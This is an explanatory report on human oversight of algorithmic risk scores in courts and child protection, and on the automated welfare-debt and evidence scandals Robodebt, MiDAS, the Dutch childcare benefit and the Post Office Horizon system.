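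McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a recommendation as a default that is costly to depart from. Suppose a judge counts jailing someone needlessly as a cost of 1 and releasing someone who then offends as a cost of 3. The judge should release anyone whose risk is at or below

1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 25%.

Suppose that an offence by someone released against a recommendation of jail adds a penalty of 2 for the judge, in bad press or an awkward inquiry. The limit falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 3 + 2), or about 17%. A judge who puts a defendant's risk at 20%, after considering the machine's forecast, would now jail a defendant they would otherwise have released. The judge's private information then counts for less than it should.

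The Kentucky result fits the same arithmetic in reverse. If a recommendation of release halves the judge's share of the blame, the weight the judge gives a bad release falls from 3 to 1.5, and the risk limit for release rises to 1 ÷ 2.5, or 40%. Judges would then release more people without thinking anyone safer than before. Another possible explanation is that some judges may have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature, which wrote it.

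Virginia designed its scores for sex offenders only to permit longer sentences for those at high risk, yet average sentences fell. Low scores may have protected lenient judges here too. In interviews, judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended.

If officials do fear departing from a recommendation, a designer can have the system make fewer recommendations. McLaughlin and Spiess show that a system should give recommendations less often when officials stand to lose by overriding one, and that it can help to give none when its prediction is uncertain. Officials then lose some information but feel free to use their own information.

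### Child-protection teams

The best results from people using a score come from child protection. Staff at US agencies have minutes to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 observations in one county, where teams of about five social workers meet every weekday morning to review new reports. For families chosen at random, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that estimated how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years. The score was based on records the team could already see. Teams were free to ignore it, but consulted it in at least 73% of these decisions.

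Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% among children whose teams had access to the score. The teams investigated no more families than before, so the gain came from investigating different families. They also investigated low-scoring Black children less often, with no clear rise in harm, but only 4% of the children in the sample were Black.

Surprisingly, teams with the score did not investigate more of the high-scoring children. Grimon and Mills analysed the notes from the teams' discussions and found more attention to things the score left out, such as family structure and recent changes at home. They think this is because the score saved the teams from searching through old files, which left more time for the current allegation. The teams may also have looked for children a visit would help, rather than those at the highest risk. For legal and practical reasons, the trial had no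 group in which the algorithm decided alone, but the researchers' simulations suggest that teams with the score did better than the score would have done by itself.

A second trial, in Northampton County, had a similar outcome. Supervisors received a score for some of 4,752 referrals over 14 months. According to *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), access to the score led to more foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and fewer later reports of maltreatment. These supervisors seem to have acted on the score more directly. Later reports are a weaker measure than injuries because they depend on somebody noticing the maltreatment and reporting it.

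Child-protection staff had two advantages over the bail judges. They had fresh information that the score lacked, and in the first trial they decided in groups, which may average out some of the noise in individual judgements.

### Do people and machines do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large effect, but did worse than the better of the two by 0.23 standard deviations. An institution interested only in accuracy would therefore usually have done better to use whichever was more accurate alone.

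The average combines opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. One study in the collection used the same experimental design for several tasks, and two of them show this difference.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
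|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who were barely better than chance at judging hotel reviews also could not tell when the AI was wrong, and their changes to its answers resulted in 4 fewer correct answers in every 100. When the task was identifying birds, people's changes added 17 correct answers in every 100. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

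Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average, although both have been studied heavily. The kind of task did matter. Combinations of people and AI lost accuracy on decisions, while the estimated effect on creative work such as writing was positive but uncertain. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person saw the AI's output and then made the whole decision. Only three experiments divided the work in advance so that the person and the AI each did the part they were better at. The Swedish breast-screening trial did something similar on a large scale by letting the system decide how many radiologists read each scan.

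These experiments used AI from 2023 or earlier, and many participants were students or online workers. Systems have improved greatly since then. If the split still holds, giving a human the final say now lowers accuracy on more tasks. The child-protection trials are a reason not to apply this finding mechanically, because staff there knew things that the system did not.

### Trusting too much and too little

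People who oversee a machine can accept its bad advice, which is called automation bias. They can also ignore its good advice, often after seeing it make a mistake. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. In hospitals, staff who see too many warnings stop reacting to them, which is known as alert fatigue.

Judges in the courts described above mostly neglected the recommendations, though partly because they had other aims. University admissions officers may do the same. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective US university. They built two equally accurate models that put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, and showed admissions officers a score from one or the other at random. Getting the more favourable score hardly changed an applicant's chance of admission.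 This protected applicants from an arbitrary choice between models, but officers who barely respond to a score also gain little from it.

Automation bias appears where people have little to do except approve. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which human monitors were less likely to intervene when recommendations were least accurate. But they also describe a study of a child-abuse hotline where staff were less likely to follow a score when the computer displayed it wrongly, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The hotline staff could compare the score with a case file and the caller's account, which probably helped them notice the errors.

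Discretion can also introduce bias that the score did not have. Lee and colleagues summarise an earlier study by Albright, which found that Kentucky judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for comparable White ones. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, however, child-welfare workers narrowed the gap between the rates at which Black and White children were selected for investigation, from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%.

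How often officials override a recommendation depends on resources as well as trust. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models an official who can make only a few overrides because places or a manager's patience are limited. Suppose one override is left and two cases are still to come. An override would achieve nothing in half of all cases and bring an average gain of 10 in the rest. Saving it for the second case is therefore worth 5 on average, so the official should use it on the first only if the gain there exceeds 5. In records from homelessness services in St. Louis, caseworkers departed from the usual pattern of placements more often when housing places had just come free, and also on Mondays. The researchers inferred that pattern from past decisions, so the caseworkers were not overriding a computer, and staffing schedules may explain the Monday increase. Still,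 a low override rate in a crowded service may mean that staff have nowhere better to send people rather than that they agree with the system.

### Losing the skill to disagree

Officials can correct a machine only if they can still do the job without it. The best-known warning that they may lose this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for growths that could turn into cancer. AI systems can highlight likely growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced such a system, and looked only at examinations done without it. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards, a fall of about a fifth.

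The doctors were experienced, which makes the fall more worrying. But the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the difference. It also did not test whether the doctors would have recovered with practice.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, set out how to measure such a loss. They define a "skilling effect" as the difference in results, at a given moment, between people who have just lost a tool they were used to and people who never had it. To estimate it, they would randomly assign some staff always to have the tool, some never to have it, and others to gain or lose it at different times. Because staff are compared at the same moment, changes in patients and workloads over time don't distort the comparison.

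Few trials can detect how people's behaviour changes as they get used to a tool. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, and only 51 dealt with such changes. In many trials, the same person decides some cases with the tool and others without it. If using the tool makes that person worse at deciding without it, the tool looks better by comparison than it is.

A loss of skill matters a great deal if the institution counts on doctors to notice when the system fails, because their overrides get worse as people come to rely on the machine more. The loss matters less if the system is always available and better than any doctor.

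### Can human oversight excuse a bad system?

Because of worries about automated decisions, many laws and policies require a human to review them. Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect, since they defer to bad advice, reject good advice and often cannot tell which is which. In his view, the requirement then does harm by making a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the employee who had the final say but little real control.

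Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that one suits the decision at all and produce evidence that its planned oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case.

The mid-Atlantic bail study supports the first part of Green's argument, since most judges there made the algorithm's results worse. The Kentucky study partly supports the point about blame, though blame there moved from the judge to the people behind the recommendation, the reverse of what Green fears.

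The child-protection trials are the strongest evidence for leaving officials some discretion. Teams given a score they were free to ignore protected children better than teams without one, and probably better than the score alone would have. Discretion mattered for a different reason in Virginia, where the state would have jailed many more young people for the sake of accurate prediction if judges had not stood in the way. Officials can also notice when a case is unlike anything the system was built for, a benefit that barely shows up in average error rates.

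These replies defend human judgement in particular settings, but they don't remove the need for the evidence Green demands. Angelova and colleagues point out that no single oversight rule suits every decision-maker, since the freedom to override improved the decisions of one judge in ten and worsened those of the rest. An agency that records its overrides and their outcomes can start to find out whether its own overseers improve decisions, though selective labels will hide some of the outcomes.

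## Automatic debt and fraud decisions in welfare systems

Officials cannot correct a system's mistakes if their agency has taken them out of the process. In the 2010s two welfare schemes, Robodebt in Australia and MiDAS in Michigan, turned mismatches between records into debts and fraud findings, often before any official had looked at the case. In the Netherlands officials still handled cases, but they applied rules under which a small gap in a parent's paperwork could cost the family a whole year of childcare benefit. Amsterdam's welfare pilot was partly an attempt to avoid repeating that scandal.

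### Averaging income in Australia

Australia pays unemployment and similar benefits fortnightly, and the law bases each payment on what the person earned in that fortnight. The tax office's records are less detailed because employers report what they paid someone over a period, which can be the whole financial year.

Between 2015 and 2019 the Department of Human Services used computers to compare people's tax records with the income they had declared to the department. Where the tax record showed more income, the department asked the person to explain. If the person did not give a satisfactory explanation, the system used income averaging, which meant dividing the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights in the period and recalculating the benefit as though the person had earned that amount in each.

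Suppose somebody earns A$26,000 in half a year, then loses the job and draws benefits for the other half, correctly declaring no income. The employer has reported only the yearly total. Under a simplified version of the rules, recipients may earn A$150 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and each dollar above that reduces the benefit by 50 cents.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
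|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Correct reduction in benefit | No benefit paid | A$0 |
| Reduction based on the average | No benefit paid | A$425 |

The last figure is (A$1,000 − A$150) × 0.5. Over 13 fortnights it adds up to a debt of A$5,525, none of which the person owes. The scheme could automatically add a 10% penalty, which would bring the bill to A$6,077.50.

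If the employer had reported the real dates of the job, averaging would have assigned A$2,000 to each fortnight worked and nothing to the others, and no debt would have appeared. Averaging is accurate only for people with steady pay throughout the period, so even with the right dates it produces wrong fortnightly figures for casual workers whose pay changes from one fortnight to the next.

A royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints its overview, according to which matching tax and benefit records was an old practice. Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest mismatches and the strongest signs of overpayment. They contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to supply details. Robodebt began with 866,857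 mismatches from three financial years.

The Royal Commission pointed out that a mismatch does not necessarily mean an overpayment, and that earlier reviews had probably found most of the money. Real debts were therefore likely to be rarer among the remaining files. Even a sound method would have produced more false positives there than among the files that officers had picked.

### Making recipients disprove a debt

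Robodebt reversed the burden of proof by requiring recipients to show that they did not owe a debt. Previously, the department had to find evidence that they did.

The department asked recipients first, which had some justification because they knew when they had worked and might have the payslips. But it was asking about income from up to five years earlier, and its own website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or were unhelpful. The department had legal powers to demand records from employers, which recipients lacked, but it made little use of them under the new process.

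Many people never replied. The department wrote to old postal addresses and to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked. It left the compliance section's telephone number off the letters to push people towards its website. In 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department had reason to expect that it would average the income of most of the others.

Replying did not always help either. Some people logged on and correctly confirmed the employer's yearly figure, but nobody had warned them that the system would then average it. By 27 January 2017 averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online scheme. The debt notices did not explain the calculation.

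A German debtor can stop a payment order just by objecting, but people who objected to a Robodebt notice needed evidence. Failing to reply was also poor evidence that someone owed money, since the letter might have gone to the wrong address.

### Refunds and compensation

In September 2016 the department went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. Its officers had previously reviewed that many files in a year. By Christmas, newspapers had carried many reports of wrong debts. The scheme still continued until November 2019, when the government was about to settle a case brought by one recipient, Deanna Amato. As part of the settlement, the Federal Court declared that averaged tax data could not establish a debt.

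*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment that approved the latest compensation, put the unlawful debts at no less than A$1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million of this from about 381,000 of them. It has since refunded that money and cancelled the remaining debts.

Some of these people did owe money. The debts were unlawful because averaging alone could not prove them, but when the department recalculated some cases from other evidence, it found that the person owed at least as much as they had paid. The total is therefore a poor measure of how often the system was wrong.

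An initial class action brought victims another A$112 million in 2021. The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of documents about what officials had known, and two victims sought to reopen the settlement so they could argue that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to it. The government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation and up to A$73.5 million in costs, and Beach approved the deal on 23 June 2026.

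Under the settlement, people who lost money to an unlawful debt can take A$1,750 without proving harm. Those who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least what they had paid, can get A$1,000 if they show that the demand harmed them. Anyone eligible can ask for an individual assessment instead, with up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to that death.

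About 125,000 victims of Australia's robodebt scheme are due compensation, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. In October 2026, the benefits agency Services Australia expected fixed payments to run until March 2027 and individually assessed payments to start in mid-2028, nearly nine years after the scheme ended (*New robodebt class action settlement*).

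SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That roughly equals the unlawful debts plus the two settlements, so most of it seems to be money the government had no lawful basis to claim. The government had expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

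### From mismatch to fraud in Michigan

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, went further than Robodebt by accusing people of fraud. Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017), a summary of the state auditor general's work, says MiDAS replaced a 30-year-old mainframe at the Unemployment Insurance Agency in October 2013. Government Technology reports that the system decided fraud cases without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015. It also reviewed cases from as early as 2007.

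The state's technology department said the $47 million system was designed to work without human intervention, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016).

Claimants described the process in a federal lawsuit, Cahoo v. SAS Analytics. MiDAS compared benefit claims with employers' wage records, spreading each person's quarterly pay evenly across the weeks. When it found a mismatch, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, or the answer failed the software's checks, it recorded fraud.

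Suppose a worker earns $5,200 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses the job and claims $300 a week for the other nine. Averaged over the quarter, the pay is $400 a week, so the worker appears to have hidden a job throughout the claim. The alleged fraud is the full $2,700 in benefits. Michigan Public (2016) reported that the state could take up to four times the amount of an alleged fraud from wages and tax refunds, which in this example is up to $10,800.

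Even an accurate record of the mismatch would not have shown fraud, because fraud requires intent and wage records do not show what a claimant intended. The agency also caused some of the mismatches. The auditor general found that MiDAS had approved and paid benefits, then reversed the approvals and treated the payments as wrongly obtained.

MiDAS, Michigan's unemployment system, flagged 53,633 cases for fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state later reviewed some of these cases and found that 93% of the flags were wrong. The review covered cases that the computer had decided on its own, so the 93% should not be applied to all the flags. The agency then admitted to about 20,000 false accusations, which implies that it had reviewed roughly 21,500 cases. *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018) later put the number of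 people wrongly accused at more than 34,000.

The auditor general found that only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed were upheld. That figure could have exaggerated the overall error rate, since people who appeal are more likely to have a good case, but the later review of cases found a similar rate. Most of the accused could not have corrected the errors by appealing, because there was a 30-day deadline and many never received a notice.

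The agency was also reviewing about 28,000 findings in which staff had been involved. The error rate in these findings was lower but still significant. Staff evidently caught some of the mistakes, though perhaps too few to make the process safe.

Michigan's unemployment agency began having employees check the computer's findings in late 2015, and a state official later apologised. In the main class action, Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency, which began in 2015, the agency argued that the claimants had sued too late and could not claim damages for a breach of the state constitution. Michigan's Supreme Court rejected the first argument in 2019 and the second in 2022, and the state then agreed to pay $20 million.

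### The Dutch law and the Dutch risk model

The Dutch tax office pays childcare benefit in advance to parents, who pass it on to a childcare provider along with a contribution of their own. In the years before 2019, the office wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered many of them to repay tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the office had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned a month later.

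People often call this an algorithm scandal, and an algorithm did play a part. A self-learning model scored applications for risk, and staff examined the ones with high scores. The model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The national data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax office €2.75 million.

The tax office's interpretation of the benefits law, not the model, determined how much a parent had to repay. Parents who could not prove paying their full share of the childcare costs lost the whole year's benefit. Suppose a year's childcare costs €12,000, of which the benefit covers €10,000, and the parent can prove paying only €1,500 of the remaining €2,000. A proportionate rule would reclaim the benefit on the unproven €500 of costs, about €417. The tax office would reclaim all €10,000. The highest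 administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading for years and abandoned it in October 2019.

The model did not select all of the victims. A fraud team investigated whole childcare agencies and stopped the benefits of parents who used them, without first establishing whether each parent had done anything wrong. Parents then had to prove their innocence, often without knowing which document was missing. The office also refused ordinary repayment plans to people it considered to have acted deliberately or with gross negligence, which made large debts far harder to cope with.

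The harsh law explains most of the financial damage, and the model helps to explain why that damage fell so heavily on people with a migrant background. Without the model, parents whom staff picked in other ways would still have lost everything under that law. If the law had been proportionate, a parent whom the model wrongly flagged would have faced an unpleasant check and perhaps a small bill.

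Dutch redress has cost much more than redress in Australia or Michigan. Every recognised victim gets at least €30,000. By the end of 2025, the recovery organisation had assessed more than 69,000 applications (Staten-Generaal). In March 2026, the government told the senate that parents had received about €40,400 on average and that payments had passed €1.7 billion (Eerste Kamer, 2026). Those figures imply about 42,000 recognised victims.

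Parents can also claim for losses beyond these payments. Another 286 parents applied between 1 April and 1 June 2026, after the deadline, according to the official gazette, Officiële bekendmakingen. The government aims to finish the financial compensation by the end of 2027. It has budgeted €11.3 billion for the whole operation, including help for children and former partners, according to the parliamentary answers on berthub.eu.

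### The three schemes compared

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data in | Yearly or part-yearly pay, declared income | Quarterly pay, benefit claims | Applications, proof of childcare payments |
| Rule | Average the pay over fortnights | Treat an unexplained mismatch as fraud | Reclaim everything if any part lacks proof |
| Notice | Letter or online message, no workings | Online questionnaire, notices that many never received | Demands that often did not name the missing proof |
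| Burden of proof | Recipient | Claimant | Parent |
| Appeal | Tribunal, whose first-level rulings stayed unpublished | 30 days | Courts that backed the harsh rule until 2019 |
| Discovery | Recipients and press in 2016, Federal Court in 2019 | Lawyers, reporters and auditors in 2015 and 2016 | A lawyer, journalists and members of parliament |

Only the Dutch scheme used machine learning, and only to choose whom to check. Robodebt's central calculation was simple enough to do in a spreadsheet. Auditors who looked only for bias or inaccuracy in a predictive model would have found nothing to examine in Robodebt and would have missed the Dutch all-or-nothing rule.

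More importantly, people under each scheme lost if they could not produce evidence, and the agency had little reason to look for it itself. An unanswered letter then produced a debt, which looked like a success in the agency's figures. In August 2015, Michigan state officials were still saying that MiDAS saved money and rooted out fraud (Michigan Public, 2015).

### Why warnings did not stop the schemes

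The Australian government received advice that averaging was legally doubtful before Robodebt began, and several times afterwards.

| Date | Warning | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services wrote that averaging might not fit the law | In March 2015 the cabinet proposal left averaging out and stated that no new law was necessary |
| Early 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked whether the scheme was legal | Officials obtained new advice supporting averaging "as a last resort", which cited no statute or case |
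| From 2017 | Tribunal members ruled that averaging could not prove a debt | The department corrected those cases, did not appeal and went on averaging |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice found averaging unlawful | Nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, gave similar advice | The government stopped relying on averaging alone two months later |

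The department could lose cases without changing the scheme. Each tribunal ruling overturned only one debt, and since nobody published the rulings, other recipients could not use them. An appeal would have risked a binding decision against the whole scheme. Leaving the law firm's advice in draft also helped the department avoid making changes.

Outside checks relied on the departments for information. The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law, after officials had given it a false explanation of why the 2014 advice no longer applied. Ministers then cited the report against critics for more than two years, so the misled inquiry protected the scheme more than having no inquiry would have.

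Inquiries have disagreed about who was to blame. The Royal Commission described dishonesty and collusion, and criticised Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, for letting cabinet be misled. In February 2015, Morrison had seen a document warning that the law would have to change, but he did not ask why the cabinet proposal omitted this warning a few weeks later.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined Morrison and five officials. It found that two of the officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had misled colleagues about the Robodebt proposal in 2015, and Serena Wilson had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission referred neither for prosecution because key admissions could not be used in a criminal court. It cleared Morrison and the other three officials. It considered Morrison entitled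 to rely on departments that had certified the proposal, one of 51 in the same budget submission. Morrison welcomed the result in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026).

The anti-corruption investigators also gave more ordinary reasons for the failure in 2015. The compliance staff who designed the scheme knew very little social security law and did not properly involve their own lawyers. A senior official pressed them to meet an unrealistic timetable and deliver the savings originally estimated. These reasons do not rule out dishonesty by a few people. A minister with dozens of proposals to approve had formal authority over the scheme, but in practice it was controlled by officials who had promised savings and had reason not to look too closely at the law.

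In the Netherlands, tax office lawyer Sandra Palmen warned managers in a March 2017 memo that the office had treated one group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them. The managers did not act on the memo, which became public only in 2020. By February 2026, Palmen was the junior minister in charge of redress and signed the government's progress report (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026). In Michigan, the known warnings about MiDAS came mostly from outside the agency, and the state auditor general did much to confirm them.

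The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that legal advice go to cabinet with a proposal, that agencies record their reasons for leaving advice in draft, and that the tribunal publish first-level rulings that raise important legal questions. It also recommended a legal duty for officials to help the Ombudsman. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, Australia has since adopted the changes to the budget process and to agencies' dealings with the Ombudsman. Rights to be given reasons for a decision and to have it reviewed would help the people affected, but they would not make managers act on a warning from their own staff.

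### Did the computers only carry out policy?

Defenders of such schemes can argue that the fault lay in the policy, which officials would have applied just as harshly by hand. This is largely right for the Netherlands, where staff did much of the damage themselves and would have reclaimed the same €10,000 without an automated system.

Michigan's policy was to penalise people for intentional fraud, but MiDAS, the state's automated unemployment insurance system, departed from that policy by treating a failure to respond as evidence of intent. The agency had delegated a judgement that the available data could not support.

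Robodebt is harder to classify because accounts differ on how officers had used income averaging before it. Witnesses told the anti-corruption investigators that officers had long used averaging as a last resort, and two of the scheme's designers honestly believed that the computer was doing the same thing in principle. The Royal Commission thought officers had used it in a more limited way, often with the recipient's agreement. On either account, officers had usually looked for better evidence first. The automated scheme kept averaging but dropped most of that search.

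The policy also depended on automation. The anti-corruption investigators concluded that automatic averaging was the only way to achieve the projected savings. At the old rate of 20,000 files a year, compliance officers would have needed 43 years to review the first 866,857 mismatches. The cost of their time had limited how many people a bad rule could affect, and staff had been in contact with each person before issuing a debt. The department removed both safeguards when it automated the work, then had to hire large numbers of temporary staff to deal with the enquiries.

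## Computer output as evidence in criminal cases

British courts convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run most local post offices, because of figures from a faulty accounting system called Horizon. Unlike a welfare agency, which can demand money without going to court first, a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the defendant can challenge the evidence. These safeguards ought to expose a computer's mistakes, but they failed to do so in the Horizon trials for more than a decade.

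### How a software fault became a shortfall

In 1999 the Post Office began using Horizon, a computer system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu. Horizon recorded each transaction at the counter and kept a running total of the cash the branch should hold. At the end of each accounting period the sub-postmaster counted the cash. If the count was lower than Horizon's total, the Post Office expected the sub-postmaster to pay the shortfall.

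A shortfall can mean that somebody stole money, that somebody made a mistake, or that the total is wrong. In 2015 a screen froze at the Dalmellington branch in Scotland while a member of staff was recording an £8,000 cash delivery. Each further press of Enter recorded the delivery again, so it was recorded four times in all. Horizon's total was then £24,000 too high, and the branch seemed to have lost that amount although no cash was missing.

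Sub-postmasters could check their own tills and receipts, but they could not see Fujitsu's records of known faults. Nor could they tell when Fujitsu staff had altered a branch's accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied was possible. They also had to accept Horizon's figures before they could start the next accounting period. Some who could not pay the shortfall Horizon showed signed accounts that they knew did not match the cash. This was itself a crime, false accounting, so a software fault could lead an honest person to commit an offence that was easy to prove. Many pleaded guilty to it in the hope of avoiding a theft charge and prison.

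### What the Post Office and Fujitsu knew

Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. He found that Fujitsu employees knew Horizon had bugs and that Post Office officials should have known it was faulty, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system*. Managers at both organisations nevertheless kept up the fiction that its data were accurate.

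The Post Office brought most of the cases as a private prosecutor. It was therefore the alleged victim, investigator and prosecutor, and it decided what to tell the defence about a system its whole business relied on. At Seema Misra's trial in 2010, the defence argued that Horizon might have caused the shortfall and asked for more of its data. A Fujitsu engineer gave evidence for the prosecution, and the jury convicted Misra. She was pregnant when she received a 15-month sentence. The Court of Appeal overturned her conviction in 2021.

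More than 500 sub-postmasters sued the Post Office together, which allowed them to pay for a computer expert and obtain Fujitsu's internal fault records. Computer Weekly reports that the case ended in December 2019 with proof that computer errors had caused shortfalls. The Post Office paid the group £58 million, but most of it went on legal fees. Few people facing a criminal charge alone could have afforded the same investigation.

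### The presumption that a computer was working

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 once required English prosecutors to show that a computer-produced document was reliable before it could be admitted as evidence. They had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been working properly at the time, or that any fault had not affected the document.

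The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing the section in 1997 because it "serves no useful purpose", according to the Law Gazette. The Post Office had supported the change, telling the Commission in 1995 that the rule was "somewhat onerous" for prosecutors, as Computer Weekly later revealed. It said that it might need computerised accounts to prosecute sub-postmasters, and that such cases could fail on technical requirements.

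Parliament repealed the section in 1999, with effect from 2000. The legal commentator David Allen Green explains in *Computer says guilty* (2023) that an older presumption from case law then returned. Courts now assume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If the defence shows that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution must prove that it was working, according to the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). A defendant needs information about the system to show even a possible fault.

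The case for the presumption is that doing without it would burden prosecutors and courts. Almost every prosecution now uses some computer record, and the old section, if restored, might cover every text message and email. Courts also handle huge numbers of minor cases, such as driving offences, in which nobody doubts the records. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) refer to "potentially severe consequences" if prosecutors had to prove in every case that a computer worked.

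The presumption is also true of most records, but prosecutors do not choose records at random. Suppose that in one year 100 of 10,000 branches have a shortfall because somebody stole money, and another 50 have one because of a software fault. The accounts are free of software faults in 99.5% of branches. Yet among the 150 branches with a shortfall, the software is to blame in

50 ÷ (100 + 50) = 1 in 3.

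A court that assumes the system was working because it nearly always does is relying on how the system performs across all branches, rather than only those where its output suggested a crime. The same base-rate problem affects fraud flags, and it is most serious where the computer's output is the only sign that a crime took place.

It is less clear what part the presumption played in the Horizon convictions. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* notes that, as far as its author knows, nobody ever cited the presumption in a sub-postmaster's case. The old rule might not have saved the defendants, because courts had accepted evidence from people who merely used a computer at work, and Fujitsu had staff willing to testify that Horizon was reliable. A duty to hand over the fault records would probably have helped defendants more than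 a general statement that the system worked.

### Convictions, exonerations and compensation

The Post Office scandal led to about 1,000 prosecutions, and all but 50 to 60 of the defendants were convicted, according to City AM. About 236 people went to prison. The inquiry heard of 13 suicides that may be connected to the scandal.

The Court of Appeal at first cleared people one at a time. In 2024 Parliament took the unusual step of quashing a whole class of convictions by statute, accepting that this might also clear some guilty people. *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from 're-traumatising' redress system* (The Justice Gap, 2026) reports that the Ministry of Justice had identified 611 convictions covered by the Act, and that another 174 people had not answered letters asking about their convictions. A lawyer for the victims thought many were too traumatised or mistrustful to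 reply.

By 30 September 2026 the government had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 claimants (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*). Most of them had never faced prosecution but had lost money or their branches. In October the department announced an independent investigation into software that branches used before Horizon. One such program, Capture, ran from floppy disks on standalone computers. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords that the first appeal against a Capture conviction had reached the Court of Appeal and that the Post Office was opposing it (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

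No one has yet faced trial over the scandal. By May 2026 the police had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest under caution and hoped to send files to prosecutors in early 2028, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*.

### Reform in England and Wales

The government asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. It wanted any reform to cover output that software generates, such as accounts or fraud alerts, but not material that a device merely records, such as messages and photographs. It would also exclude breathalyser readings. The base-rate argument applies to these readings too, since a high one often starts the case, although police may use only breathalyser models that the government has approved.

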